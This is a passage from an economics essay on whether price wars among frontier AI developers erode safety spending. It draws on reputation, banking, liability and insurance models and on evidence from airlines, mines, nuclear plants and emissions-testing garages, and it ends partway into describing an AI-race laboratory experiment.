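In Li Gan's race model, every lab has the same safety budget, however little it earns. Economists who study product quality, banking and accidents instead ask why a firm interested only in profit would pay for a precaution. Usually it pays because carelessness could cost it more. A price war can reduce what the firm has to lose without making the precaution cheaper.

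### What a firm loses by cheating

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty. Customers can't check quality before they buy, but they find out afterwards and tell each other. A firm that passes off a poor product as a good one makes extra money once, then loses every customer who would pay for quality. It therefore keeps its promise only if the present value of its future profits exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

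Suppose a developer earns a profit of 100 a year from customers who believe that it tests its models thoroughly. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those future profits are worth 1,000 today. Skipping the tests for one release would save 400 but forfeit those profits, so the developer runs the tests. If a price war then cuts the yearly profit to 30, the future profits are worth only 300, and the developer skips the tests.

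If competition pushes the price down until it just covers costs, firms have no future profits to lose, so every firm cheats on quality. Customers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality, so good products disappear from the market even though customers would have paid more for them.

Only costs a firm can still avoid matter here, so money already sunk in something nobody else can use, such as a brand, doesn't count. A developer with a healthy gross profit margin but no operating profit can therefore still have a good deal to lose while its current models sell. The cost of training the next model, however, is still avoidable. If prices fall so far that new models never earn back that cost, a good reputation is worth only what the current models will bring in before they become outdated.

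A firm's honesty also depends on how quickly customers notice cheating. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how far above cost the price must be to keep a firm honest. Suppose a precaution adds *s* to the cost of each sale, the yearly interest rate is *r*, and customers have a chance *d* each year of noticing that a firm has dropped the precaution. If the firm earns *m* on each sale, its future profits are worth *m*/*r*, and cheating carries a chance *d* of losing them. Keeping the precaution is worthwhile when *dm*/*r* is at least *s*, so the profit on each sale must be at least *rs*/*d*.

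In the next table, a hypothetical developer spends $4 to process a million tokens, including $0.50 on precautions. The interest rate is 10 percent. A price war lowers the developer's price from $8 to $5 per million tokens.

| Chance per year that customers notice | Profit needed | Lowest price that sustains the precaution | At $8 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.05 | $4.05 | Kept | Kept |
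| 10% | $0.50 | $4.50 | Kept | Kept |
| 2% | $2.50 | $6.50 | Kept | Dropped |
| 0.5% | $10.00 | $14.00 | Dropped | Dropped |

The price war changes the developer's behaviour only in the third row. Customers notice wrong answers within days, so even a thin profit gives a developer reason to keep its answers accurate. A precaution against a rare disaster probably belongs in the bottom row, where it didn't pay even at $8. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of qualities that buyers may not detect even after buying the product.

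The effect of thinner margins also depends on sales volume. Monitoring adds a cost to every answer, so the profit on each token matters, as in the table, but a testing programme costs the same however many customers a model has. If lower prices bring in enough new business, a developer may have more to lose in total, and so more reason to pay for tests, even with a thinner profit margin.

Competition might not destroy the premium if customers see a difference between careful and careless developers. In both theories, the high price survives the entry of new firms because customers who understand the market distrust anyone who offers costly hidden quality at a low price. A careful developer could keep charging $6.50 while careless ones competed for the rest of the market at $5. In a commoditized market, customers see no difference between the two, so nobody pays $6.50.

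A minimum standard reduces how much firms can save by cheating, so less profit is needed to keep them honest. If inspectors could make firms spend 35 of the 50 cents, cheating would save only 15 cents, and the lowest workable price in the third row would fall from $6.50 to $4.75. Firms would then keep taking the precaution during the price war. Shapiro points out that such a standard makes a good reputation less valuable, which gives trusted firms a reason to oppose it.

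### Future profits as a stake

Banks face a similar choice when they lend depositors' money. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, argue that competition reduces banks' profits, which makes a bank's future worth less and gives it less reason to lend carefully. In their model, a bank can make safe loans or risky ones. The risky loans return less on average but more when they succeed, and deposit insurance protects depositors if the loans fail. A regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors.

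In an invented example, a bank with no money of its own lends out 100 in deposits. Safe loans return 110. Risky loans return 116 four times out of five and 70 otherwise, or 106.8 on average. Competition for deposits then raises the interest rate the bank must pay.

| | Bank pays 4% | Bank pays 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to depositors | 104 | 108 |
| Yearly profit from safe loans | 6 | 2 |
| Average yearly profit from risky loans | 9.6 | 6.4 |
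| Extra profit from gambling | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Value of future profits from safe loans | 60 | 20 |
| Expected loss of those profits, at a 20% chance | 12 | 4 |
| What the bank does | Lends safely | Gambles |

Competition cuts the value of the bank's future by two-thirds. It also makes gambling more attractive, because the bank pays the higher interest in full only when the gamble succeeds.

Regulators can respond with a capital requirement, which makes banks put more of their own money at risk. Hellmann and colleagues find that this works, but capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits and banks have to hold an inefficiently large amount. Adding a ceiling on deposit rates works better because the ceiling protects profits directly. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum token price. Customers would then pay for the developers' good behaviour, and if the minimum price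 mainly enriched the leader, it would also enlarge the prize in the race models.

Part of the banking argument fits AI rather well. A bank that plans to gamble can offer depositors better terms than a careful bank, because it won't bear the losses. A developer that skips precautions can likewise undercut one that pays for them. Careless firms may therefore start a price war that leads careful firms to cut their precautions too.

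A bank's own capital and its future profits can each give it a reason to avoid failure, so one can substitute for the other. The same is true of AI developers. Anthropic's large cash reserves give its shareholders something to lose even if its profits stay thin. The analogy is weaker when it comes to the punishment for failing. A bank that fails loses its licence, but American AI developers have no equivalent licence, and a government that depended on a developer might rescue it.

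### When the harm exceeds what the company is worth

A company's owners can't lose more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that people and firms take too little care when they can't pay in full for harm a court holds them responsible for. Such parties are "judgment proof", and the part they can't pay falls on somebody else.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would lower its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution saves society $500 million a year on average. If the company is worth $80 billion to its owners and the accident would wipe it out, the precaution saves them $400 million a year, so they pay for it. A price war that halves the company's value also halves their saving, to $200 million, so they stop paying, even though the precaution would still save society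 $500 million a year.

The company's value here includes its expected profits as well as its cash, since the owners lose both if it goes bankrupt. Going by PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic, that value can fall sharply when profit margins shrink.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Trout expected the claim to bankrupt most smaller startups and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would now cover it six times over. But a catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion of damage, and no developer could pay for the worst ones. Cheap copying also lets companies with far fewer assets, such as small hosts of open-weight models, enter the market.

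Compulsory insurance can restore some of the missing incentive, because a careless company pays a higher premium every year, whether or not it has an accident. According to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, insurance improves care only if insurers can observe a company's precautions. Otherwise it weakens care, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium stays the same whatever the company does. The law could instead require companies to hold more assets, but this may shut out some that could have operated usefully.

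Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, favours a specialized insurer for the few largest developers, ideally one that they own jointly. Such an insurer would have no stake in which of its customers won a race. Because safety research would benefit all its customers, it could also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Trout accepts that insurance would do little about limited liability at the largest developers, which already have more to lose than an insurer could cover, though it would do more at small ones.

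### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Much AI reaches the public through other companies' products, which raises the question of who should make it safe. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that build their customer-service chatbots on the same language model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the model's provider, bears the cost.

The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect, then bargains with each agency separately over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety data before the agencies decide how much to sell. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. An agency's own data suits its purposes better than the provider's general data. For example, if the provider's data counts only by its square root, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's.

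Each agency has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. The target depends on how much the agency's profit would fall if its costs rose. An agency with more accidents has higher costs and loses business to its rivals, so it invests more in safety than the agencies would choose if they acted together. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with moderately similar services, setting the level that each of two competing agencies chooses at 100.

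| Number of agencies | Safety level each one chooses | Level that would maximize the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 4 | 87 | 62 |
| 8 | 72 | 39 |

In this model, competition raises safety only compared with what a cartel would choose. Adding competitors lowers the safety level each agency chooses from 100 to 72. The agencies invest less because each sells less, so a given reduction in the accident rate saves each one less money. Tsoy instead says that lower profits leave firms less able to invest, but nothing in the model stops a firm from borrowing.

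The provider's safety work helps every agency, so the provider invests more as the number of agencies grows, and with enough of them it does all the safety work. But it underinvests because it has to bargain for payment. If bargaining gives it half of the value it creates, it stops once another dollar of safety work would be worth less than two dollars to the agencies. As long as the agencies make up the difference, this only wastes money, because each of them repeats work the provider could have done once. When they rely on the provider entirely, its underinvestment can make their products less safe.

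The main model has only one provider, so it can't represent a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a version with several providers. A cheaper alternative lowers the fee a provider can charge by the same amount whether or not the provider invests in safety. In this version, thinner profits don't reduce a provider's investment in safety, because its reward for investing stays the same.

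The result has limits. Tsoy notes that if nothing made switching difficult, providers would compete on price until they earned nothing from their customers and left the market. Agencies that use a free open-weight model also generally get less safety, since nobody is paid to improve it for all of them.

In the model, shifting some of the agencies' existing accident costs to the provider raises the fee to cover them and changes nothing else. New liability increases safety investment when safety work can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it can reduce that investment by making the business less profitable. A minimum safety level, for either the provider or the agencies, never lowers safety while the provider stays in business. A very strict one may drive the provider out, and this is more likely once a price war has reduced its fees.

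All of this is about accidents that cost the agencies money, not the catastrophes that Tsoy leaves out. A travel agency has little reason to pay for precautions that would stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a power grid.

### Which kinds of safety do customers pay for?

Customers have good reason to pay for safety that they can see and that protects them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that much AI safety is of this kind. Customers can't inspect a complex model, just as they can't inspect aviation software, so they can't offer more for a safer one. Developers also have weak commercial reasons to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. For example, a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the driver, and the pedestrians had no say in choosing the car.

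There is little direct evidence of what businesses will pay for a safer model, but their purchasing terms give some indication. Trout reports that developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Business customers therefore insist that developers be insured against ordinary failures, but buy from them without such cover for catastrophes. This evidence is indirect because a customer may want compensation for accidents without being willing to pay to prevent them.

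Businesses also care about the security of their own data, as the privacy promises of hosts such as Fireworks suggest. They have an even clearer reason to care about reliability, since they have to redo the work when they get wrong answers.

Customers may even prefer models with fewer precautions against misuse, as the complaints about Fable 5 suggest. These precautions mostly protect people other than the customer, and they can get in the way of legitimate work.

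Outsiders can sometimes measure safety that buyers can't see for themselves. American car insurers fund a research institute that publishes crash ratings, which buyers trust more than a manufacturer's own claims. Similar ratings for AI would make customers more likely to notice when a developer drops a precaution, so less profit would be needed to deter the developer from doing so. They would help most with reliability and security. Even a perfect rating of catastrophic risk would have less effect, because each customer would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Liability or a legal standard would have to supply the rest of the incentive.

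### When lower profits alone cut the safety budget

A firm that maximizes profit and can raise money freely would not spend less on safety just because it had less money, contrary to the simplest argument for the budget effect. If a precaution costs $10 million and saves the company $15 million in expected losses, it is worth having whether the company makes or loses a billion dollars a year, and an investor who understood this would supply the money.

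A price war can reduce the $15 million by shrinking the future profits or sales that an accident would endanger. The developer may then drop the precaution even if it has plenty of cash. Safety spending that falls along with profits is therefore not enough to establish a budget effect.

Lower profits matter in their own right when a firm can't raise money for worthwhile spending. This can easily happen with safety, because it is hard to show a lender the accidents that a precaution prevents. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout reviews, distinguish firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident from those that mainly fear it from poor profits. The first kind may take even more care than a rich firm would, while the second takes less care than limited liability alone would predict, because spending on precautions brings bankruptcy closer.

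Suppose the company in the last example is worth $1 billion to its owners, and the precaution saves them $15 million by lowering the chance of a ruinous accident by 1.5 percentage points. If cash is so short that spending the $10 million raises the chance of bankruptcy by one percentage point, the added risk costs the owners another $10 million. The precaution now loses them $5 million, so they skip it.

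Neither leading developer seemed short of money in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had ample cash, and OpenAI's investors were still covering its losses. If safety spending depends on financing, it may change little until investors stop paying and then fall sharply.

The other exception is spending that mainly benefits outsiders. A developer that does more to prevent catastrophes than its own losses would justify is in effect giving money away, and people tend to give less when they have less. Askell and colleagues point out that companies consist of people who care about their products' effect on the world, so such spending is quite plausible. The ability to borrow doesn't protect this spending, because it never earns the money back. It may include much of the work that matters most for catastrophic risk.

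Safety research that rivals can copy has a similar weakness, because the developer pays the whole cost in advance and its competitors share the benefit. Trout adds that fiercer competition leaves each firm with fewer sales to spread that cost over. Managers' short horizons make the problem worse, since most leave their jobs long before a rare accident is likely to happen.

A legal standard can protect safety spending by making it a condition of doing business. A developer short of money would then have to save elsewhere, raise its prices or leave the market. It could raise prices more easily than a developer acting alone, because its rivals would have the same costs.

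Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum asset requirements to insurance for firms in financial distress. Trout objects that a higher minimum puts more firms close to being forced to shut down. Insurance would instead turn a precaution's distant benefit into a lower premium next year, which a struggling developer could show its lenders. But the premium is also a new expense, and it could make things worse for a developer already running out of cash.

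## Thin profits, safety and innovation in other industries

Airlines are a good test of whether thin profits make firms careless, because a crash is hard to hide and the American government published the large carriers' accounts for decades. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, matched accident records to the accounts of 35 passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. The airlines averaged 1.35 accidents each per year, counting any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. Most of these accidents killed nobody.

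Rose tested whether an airline's operating profit margin in one year predicted its accident rate in the next. Comparing the two in the same year would have confused cause and effect, because crashes also reduce profits. Rose controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in risk that affected every airline in a given year. An operating profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

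This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It gets larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years, so good management, which could make an airline both safe and profitable, probably isn't the explanation.

The link was two to three times as strong among airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, and the six largest showed no clear link at all. Accidents are too rare to establish that difference firmly, so Rose also counted incidents, which are hazards that didn't end in an accident. The difference was plain there. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. However, airlines have some choice in what they report, and a careful airline may report more.

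Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, may watch them more closely. The data can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for AI because the leading developers can raise money but have no equivalent of the FAA overseeing them.

### Safer skies after deregulation

Until 1978 the American government controlled airline fares and routes, so airlines competed on service instead of price. Many people feared that price competition would undo the industry's safety record, as Rose recounts in a review of the subject, but the 1957–86 data give no sign that accident risk rose after deregulation.

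The long-term decline in accident rates helps explain this apparent contradiction. Rates fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period, largely because of better aircraft and air traffic control. A one-standard-deviation increase in profit therefore corresponded to about the same safety improvement as one year of this general progress. A struggling airline in 1986 could easily be safer than a rich one in 1976, but still less safe than it would have been with more money.

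Rose's result is also hard to apply to a price war. The calculation removes whatever affected all airlines in a given year, so it compares richer airlines with poorer ones and can't detect harm from a squeeze that hits them all. In the industry's combined figures from 1955 to 1986, low profits were not associated with more accidents, though about thirty yearly figures is a small sample.

*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes a newer study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from the profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen thinks managers who are close to a financial target trim safety spending to reach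 it, without consciously deciding to take risks. If so, the firms closest to their targets are the most dangerous, while a firm deep in losses has no target within reach to cut corners for. Anthropic, which is near break-even, would then be more likely to trim safety spending than OpenAI, whose operating loss is larger than its revenue. But one correlation from another industry is weak evidence for that comparison.

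### When cash runs short

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers far more companies than Rose's study of 35 airlines or Madsen's of 133. It uses injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percent of its assets), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work were 6.5 percent higher. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt.

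Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that had changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | These companies may differ in ways the data don't record |
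| The credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
| Swings in the price of oil | Oil companies, at their workplaces outside oil | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 companies |

The percentages assume a change in cash flow about three times as large as the real events produced, so the measured changes were nearer 2 to 4 percent. None of the three tests is convincing alone, but their results are all in the same direction. Each test involved different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

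By a rough estimate, each injury cost the company about $99,000, including lost production and higher wages for dangerous work. Companies that cut back on safety when they had less cash therefore probably skipped precautions that would have paid for themselves. This is the best field evidence for the budget effect, since a company with easy access to money would have no reason to skip them.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about companies that broke the terms of a loan, which gives the lender more control over them. Lenders pressed these companies to cut costs, which made work more dangerous for ordinary employees. Investors who attach conditions to their money may influence an AI developer in the same way, and Google's contract with Anthropic already lets Google tie funding to revenue targets.

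Other research that Cohn and Wardlaw review is mostly consistent with their findings. Indebted Chinese coal mines have more deaths, and American companies with more debt recall more products. One small study found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but it counted the violations inspectors recorded, not injuries. Airlines in financial distress also lose more baggage and run late more often. Passengers notice both immediately, so a firm in enough financial trouble will let even visible quality decline.

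However, profitable companies can also cut costs in ways that make accidents more likely. In 2005, when BP made a profit of about $22 billion, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

### What it costs to stop

Firms need money for precautions, but many precautions also require stopping work, which costs more when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these two effects in American metal mines, where prices are set by world markets and a single mine has little influence on them. Injuries and safety violations rose substantially when metal prices rose. But when a mine's owners got more cash without any increase in the value of that mine's output, injuries fell.

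Mining shows both the budget effect and the pressure to hurry, and the pressure to hurry is stronger. This is probably the field result most relevant to commoditization. It implies that a fall in prices can make an industry safer on balance, even though firms have less to spend, because an hour of maintenance costs less in lost sales. The hypothetical AI developer likewise lost less revenue from a delay after its price cut.

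Mining is an imperfect comparison because mines lose money when they stop work, but they aren't racing to release a better product than their rivals. A mine that stops for a day can sell the same ore the next day at roughly the same price, while an AI developer that stops for a month may find that a rival has released a better model.

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. Before that, regulators had let utilities recover most of their costs from customers. Critics expected the new owners to spend less on safety.

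Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Core meltdowns are too rare to compare, so Hausman used warning signs such as unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious enforcement actions. None got worse after the sales, and some improved.

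The most likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and the new owners bore that loss themselves. Faulty equipment threatens both output and safety, so they had a commercial reason to fix it. Another study, by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, found that sold reactors ran about 10 percent better, mainly because they spent less time shut down. The regulator also keeps its own inspectors at every plant.

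Hausman's result is good evidence against the idea that exposure to a market always erodes safety. It is weaker evidence about thin profits, because the new owners often earned good profits in those years. The warning signs also mostly cover faults that interrupt production, so a precaution that matters only in a meltdown could have weakened without changing any of these numbers.

### Customers who want a lenient inspector

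Garages in New York State that test car emissions work under almost the opposite conditions. If they wrongly pass a dirty car, they lose nothing and the customer is pleased. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state sets the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the following year, and repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

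Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, this means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed. The effect was slightly larger after allowing for the cars' make, age and mileage.

Bennett and colleagues couldn't observe cheating directly, and there might be other explanations, such as better mechanics in neighbourhoods with many garages. But several of their findings are hard to explain without cheating. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when rivals were near. The effect of nearby rivals was strong for cars built up to 2000 and almost absent for later ones, for which federal rules made a common way of cheating harder. New garages responded to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established ones.

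New York carried out nearly 7,000 checks on its inspectors in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. Competition still increased false passes, so a legal minimum also has to be hard to evade. The change in the rules for newer cars seems to have done more to stop competition from increasing false passes than the threat of losing a licence did.

Jie Chen and colleagues report the reverse for American companies generally, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023). They found less misconduct at companies that were more threatened by their rivals' products. Misconduct also fell after large tariff cuts suddenly exposed industries to foreign competition. Companies under more competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Companies that committed misconduct later lost business, but only if they had competitors.

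A study like this can count only misconduct that was discovered, and firms under pressure might get better at hiding it. The lower injury rates make concealment less likely to be the whole explanation. They would conflict with Cohn and Wardlaw's results if fierce competition always left companies short of money, but often it doesn't.

Competition punishes wrongdoing when customers learn of it and dislike it, but the customers in New York liked it. Air travel is somewhere in between, because passengers care about crashing but can hardly tell one airline's maintenance from another's. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and that the mainstream carriers end up about equally safe. That helps explain why price competition didn't start a race to the bottom among airlines, but it also means that a more careful airline could expect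 little extra business.

### Banks and the value of staying open

Bank regulators have argued for decades over whether competition makes banks reckless, and the evidence still conflicts. The theory from the previous section, that a bank with a valuable future lends more carefully, was meant to explain why serious trouble began only in the early 1980s, even though American deposit insurance rewarded risk-taking by charging every bank the same rate however risky it was. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributed the trouble to new competition, which had reduced the value of a bank's licence.

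*Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (Keeley, 1988), an earlier version, gives the sample as 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Those with more market power, judging by their stock market value, held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, who would have demanded higher interest from a bank they thought might fail. But a high market value may also reflect good management, which would make a bank safer whatever its competitors did.

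Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and pointed out that the theory had overlooked how competition affects borrowers. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger risks to pay it. Competition can therefore make banks safer by reducing the risks their borrowers take. De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, had already complained that the older view, that competition makes banks riskier, was encouraging regulators to favour mergers. In a later empirical test, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no trade-off between competition and stability.

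*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) provides the best recent support for Keeley. Between 1982 and 1995, American states dropped their barriers to banks from other states, at different times and for different neighbours. When California opened its market to banks from Arizona, banks in southern California were more exposed to the new competition than those in the north. Jiang and colleagues used such differences to compare 446 bank holding companies, including ones in the same state and year. Moving from fairly low to fairly high competition raised a bank's risk by about 50 percent, while its profits and the value of its licence fell.

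The method is much better than Keeley's, but it measures risk by how sharply a bank's share price moved, not by whether the bank failed. Studies of actual losses have found the opposite. An earlier study of the same barriers found fewer bad loans after states removed them. In a 2016 paper, Brian Akins and colleagues compared states during the 2008 financial crisis and found that banks facing less competition were more likely to fail.

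The effect that Boyd and de Nicoló describe has less scope in AI. Cheap loans make borrowers safer by leaving them with less debt to service, but cheap tokens give AI customers no similar reason to be careful, and they make large-scale misuse cheaper. So the stake effect may well be easier to find among AI developers than among banks, if the developers' leaders think about future profits as the theory assumes.

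### Does a close rival bring products sooner?

Processors and disk drives can show whether commoditization slows a race. Neither could cause a catastrophe, so they test only the incentive to hurry.

Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon asked in 2011 whether the chipmaker AMD had made its larger rival Intel innovate faster. They fitted a model of the market for personal computer processors to data from 1993 to 2004, then removed AMD from it. Without AMD, processor quality in the model improved 4.2 percent faster, but Intel raised its prices, which cost buyers about $12 billion a year.

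Processors last for years, so even a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Intel must offer a noticeable improvement to sell new chips, and without AMD it could charge more for that improvement. AI developers that charge by use differ, because a monopolist could keep charging for the same model every month. Losing its rivals would probably slow such a developer down, so the Intel result shouldn't be read as a forecast for AI. Open-weight models that customers have already downloaded are more like old chips, since they stay in use without earning their developer anything.

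In a 2017 paper, Mitsuru Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established manufacturers adopted the smaller drives later than newcomers did, although it cost them less. Igami attributed at least 57 percent of the gap to the fact that new drives would have taken sales from a firm's own old ones, an effect Arrow described in 1962. A firm has less reason to delay a new product if a price war destroys the profit on its existing ones. OpenAI evidently wasn't protecting its flagship, Astra, when it released the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol within a month.

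Igami and Kosuke Uetake later followed the same industry as it shrank from about a dozen manufacturers to three. The incentive to innovate rose with the first few competitors and then levelled off. If frontier AI follows that pattern, going from three developers to six would hardly change the pace of innovation, but it would double the number of firms that could cause an accident.

All three results come from models of what firms would have done in hypothetical markets, so they depend on those models being roughly right. Still, the effects are strikingly small once a market has several competitors. None is nearly as large as the slowdown that Li Gan's model produced when labs shared everything they learned.

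### What decides the direction

The safety results seem to conflict because a careless firm had more to lose in some industries than in others. Four conditions seem to matter most: whether a failure stops the firm's own income, whether a regulator enforces a minimum safety standard, whether customers can see the precaution and want it, and whether the firm is short of cash.

| Setting | Failure stops income? | Enforced minimum? | Customers reward care? | Short of cash? | What happened |
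|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants sold to independent owners | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | No | Usually not | Safety no worse, in some ways better |
| Large airlines | Yes | Yes | A little | Less often | No clear link with profit |
| Small airlines | Yes | Yes, perhaps less closely | A little | More often | More accidents after poor years |
| Indebted companies' workplaces | In part | Yes, with rare inspections | No, though workers may | Often | More injuries |
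| Metal mines | In part | Yes | No | Some | High prices raised injuries, extra cash lowered them |
| Emissions garages | No | Yes, but easy to evade | No, they reward leniency | New ones, probably | More false passes near rivals |
| Banks | Only if the bank fails | Yes, of varying strictness | No, if deposits are insured | Varies | Disputed |

The entries are judgements, and anyone who sorts seven cases after seeing the results will find some pattern. Still, two comparisons are more persuasive than the rest. Large and small airlines flew similar aircraft under the same law, but the link between profit and safety appeared mainly among the small ones. New York's garages faced the same customers whether a car dated from 2000 or 2001, but the stricter test almost eliminated the effect of competition.

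No single condition is enough to keep a firm safe. Small airlines had strong reasons to avoid crashes but still had more of them after financially bad years, so a strong incentive doesn't fully protect a firm that can't pay for safety. Money isn't enough either, since BP had plenty of it and still had serious accidents.

### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier developers resemble the nuclear plants in how everyday faults affect them. They charge mostly by use, so they lose income when their service fails, and customers notice wrong answers and can leave. Competition should therefore keep reliability and accuracy high even when profits are thin, and there is no sign so far that either has fallen.

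Misuse is closer to the case of the emissions garages. If somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer's own service isn't disrupted, and the attacker still pays to use the model. Some legitimate customers also prefer a model that refuses less, so a developer that relaxes its restrictions may gain business, at least until a scandal. Small hosts of open-weight models, like the new garages, have few customers to lose and a strong need to attract some. The same problem could arise among outside firms that test models if developers can choose their own testers and switch to more lenient ones.

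A catastrophe might well end an AI developer's income, since a government could shut the company down. But the catastrophe would have to be traceable to that developer, and everyone else's losses could far exceed the company's value. An airline that saves money on maintenance puts its own aircraft and passengers at risk on every flight, whereas an AI developer could save money on tests for catastrophic misuse for years without any loss showing in its accounts.

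No American regulator sets minimum safety standards for AI comparable to those in aviation or nuclear power. A California law of 2025 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model or places permanent inspectors in their offices. New York's experience suggests that such rules will restrain a developer under commercial pressure only where outsiders can check compliance independently.

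Cash was the only one of these conditions that favoured the leading developers in late 2026. Smaller developers and hosts have less of it to fall back on, so if AI follows the same pattern as airlines, thin profits will harm safety at those companies first. However, the FAA may have protected the large airlines more than their finances did, in which case rich AI developers lack that protection too.

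The mining study gives some reason for optimism, since lower prices should make it cheaper to pause. By the autumn, token prices had fallen, but use had grown so much that a week's delay cost Anthropic more than it had in the spring. Pausing would become cheaper for an AI developer, as it does for a mine when ore prices fall, only if token prices fell faster than use grew.

The sizes of these effects don't transfer easily to AI. Ordinary financial differences changed accidents and injuries by 2 to 12 percent, which would be tolerable in most industries. OpenAI's adjusted operating profit margin of minus 109 percent is far outside anything Rose observed. Flying was also becoming safer every year, whereas each new generation of AI models can bring dangers that the previous safeguards weren't built for. These researchers could count crashes, injuries or false passes. Nobody has a comparable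 count of catastrophes caused by AI, so a developer could reduce its precautions considerably before any study of this kind detected it.

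## Experiments on competition and risk-taking

In a laboratory, researchers can count every precaution that people skip and vary the competition while holding everything else constant. But the participants are usually students or online volunteers playing for a few pounds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to simulating an AI race.

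### A race for two pounds

In one experiment, pairs of people recruited online played companies racing each other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Players also earned up to 2.4 points a round, and unsafe moves always paid more than safe ones.

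Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. A winner who made unsafe moves in half the rounds of the 60 percent version therefore faced a 30 percent risk.

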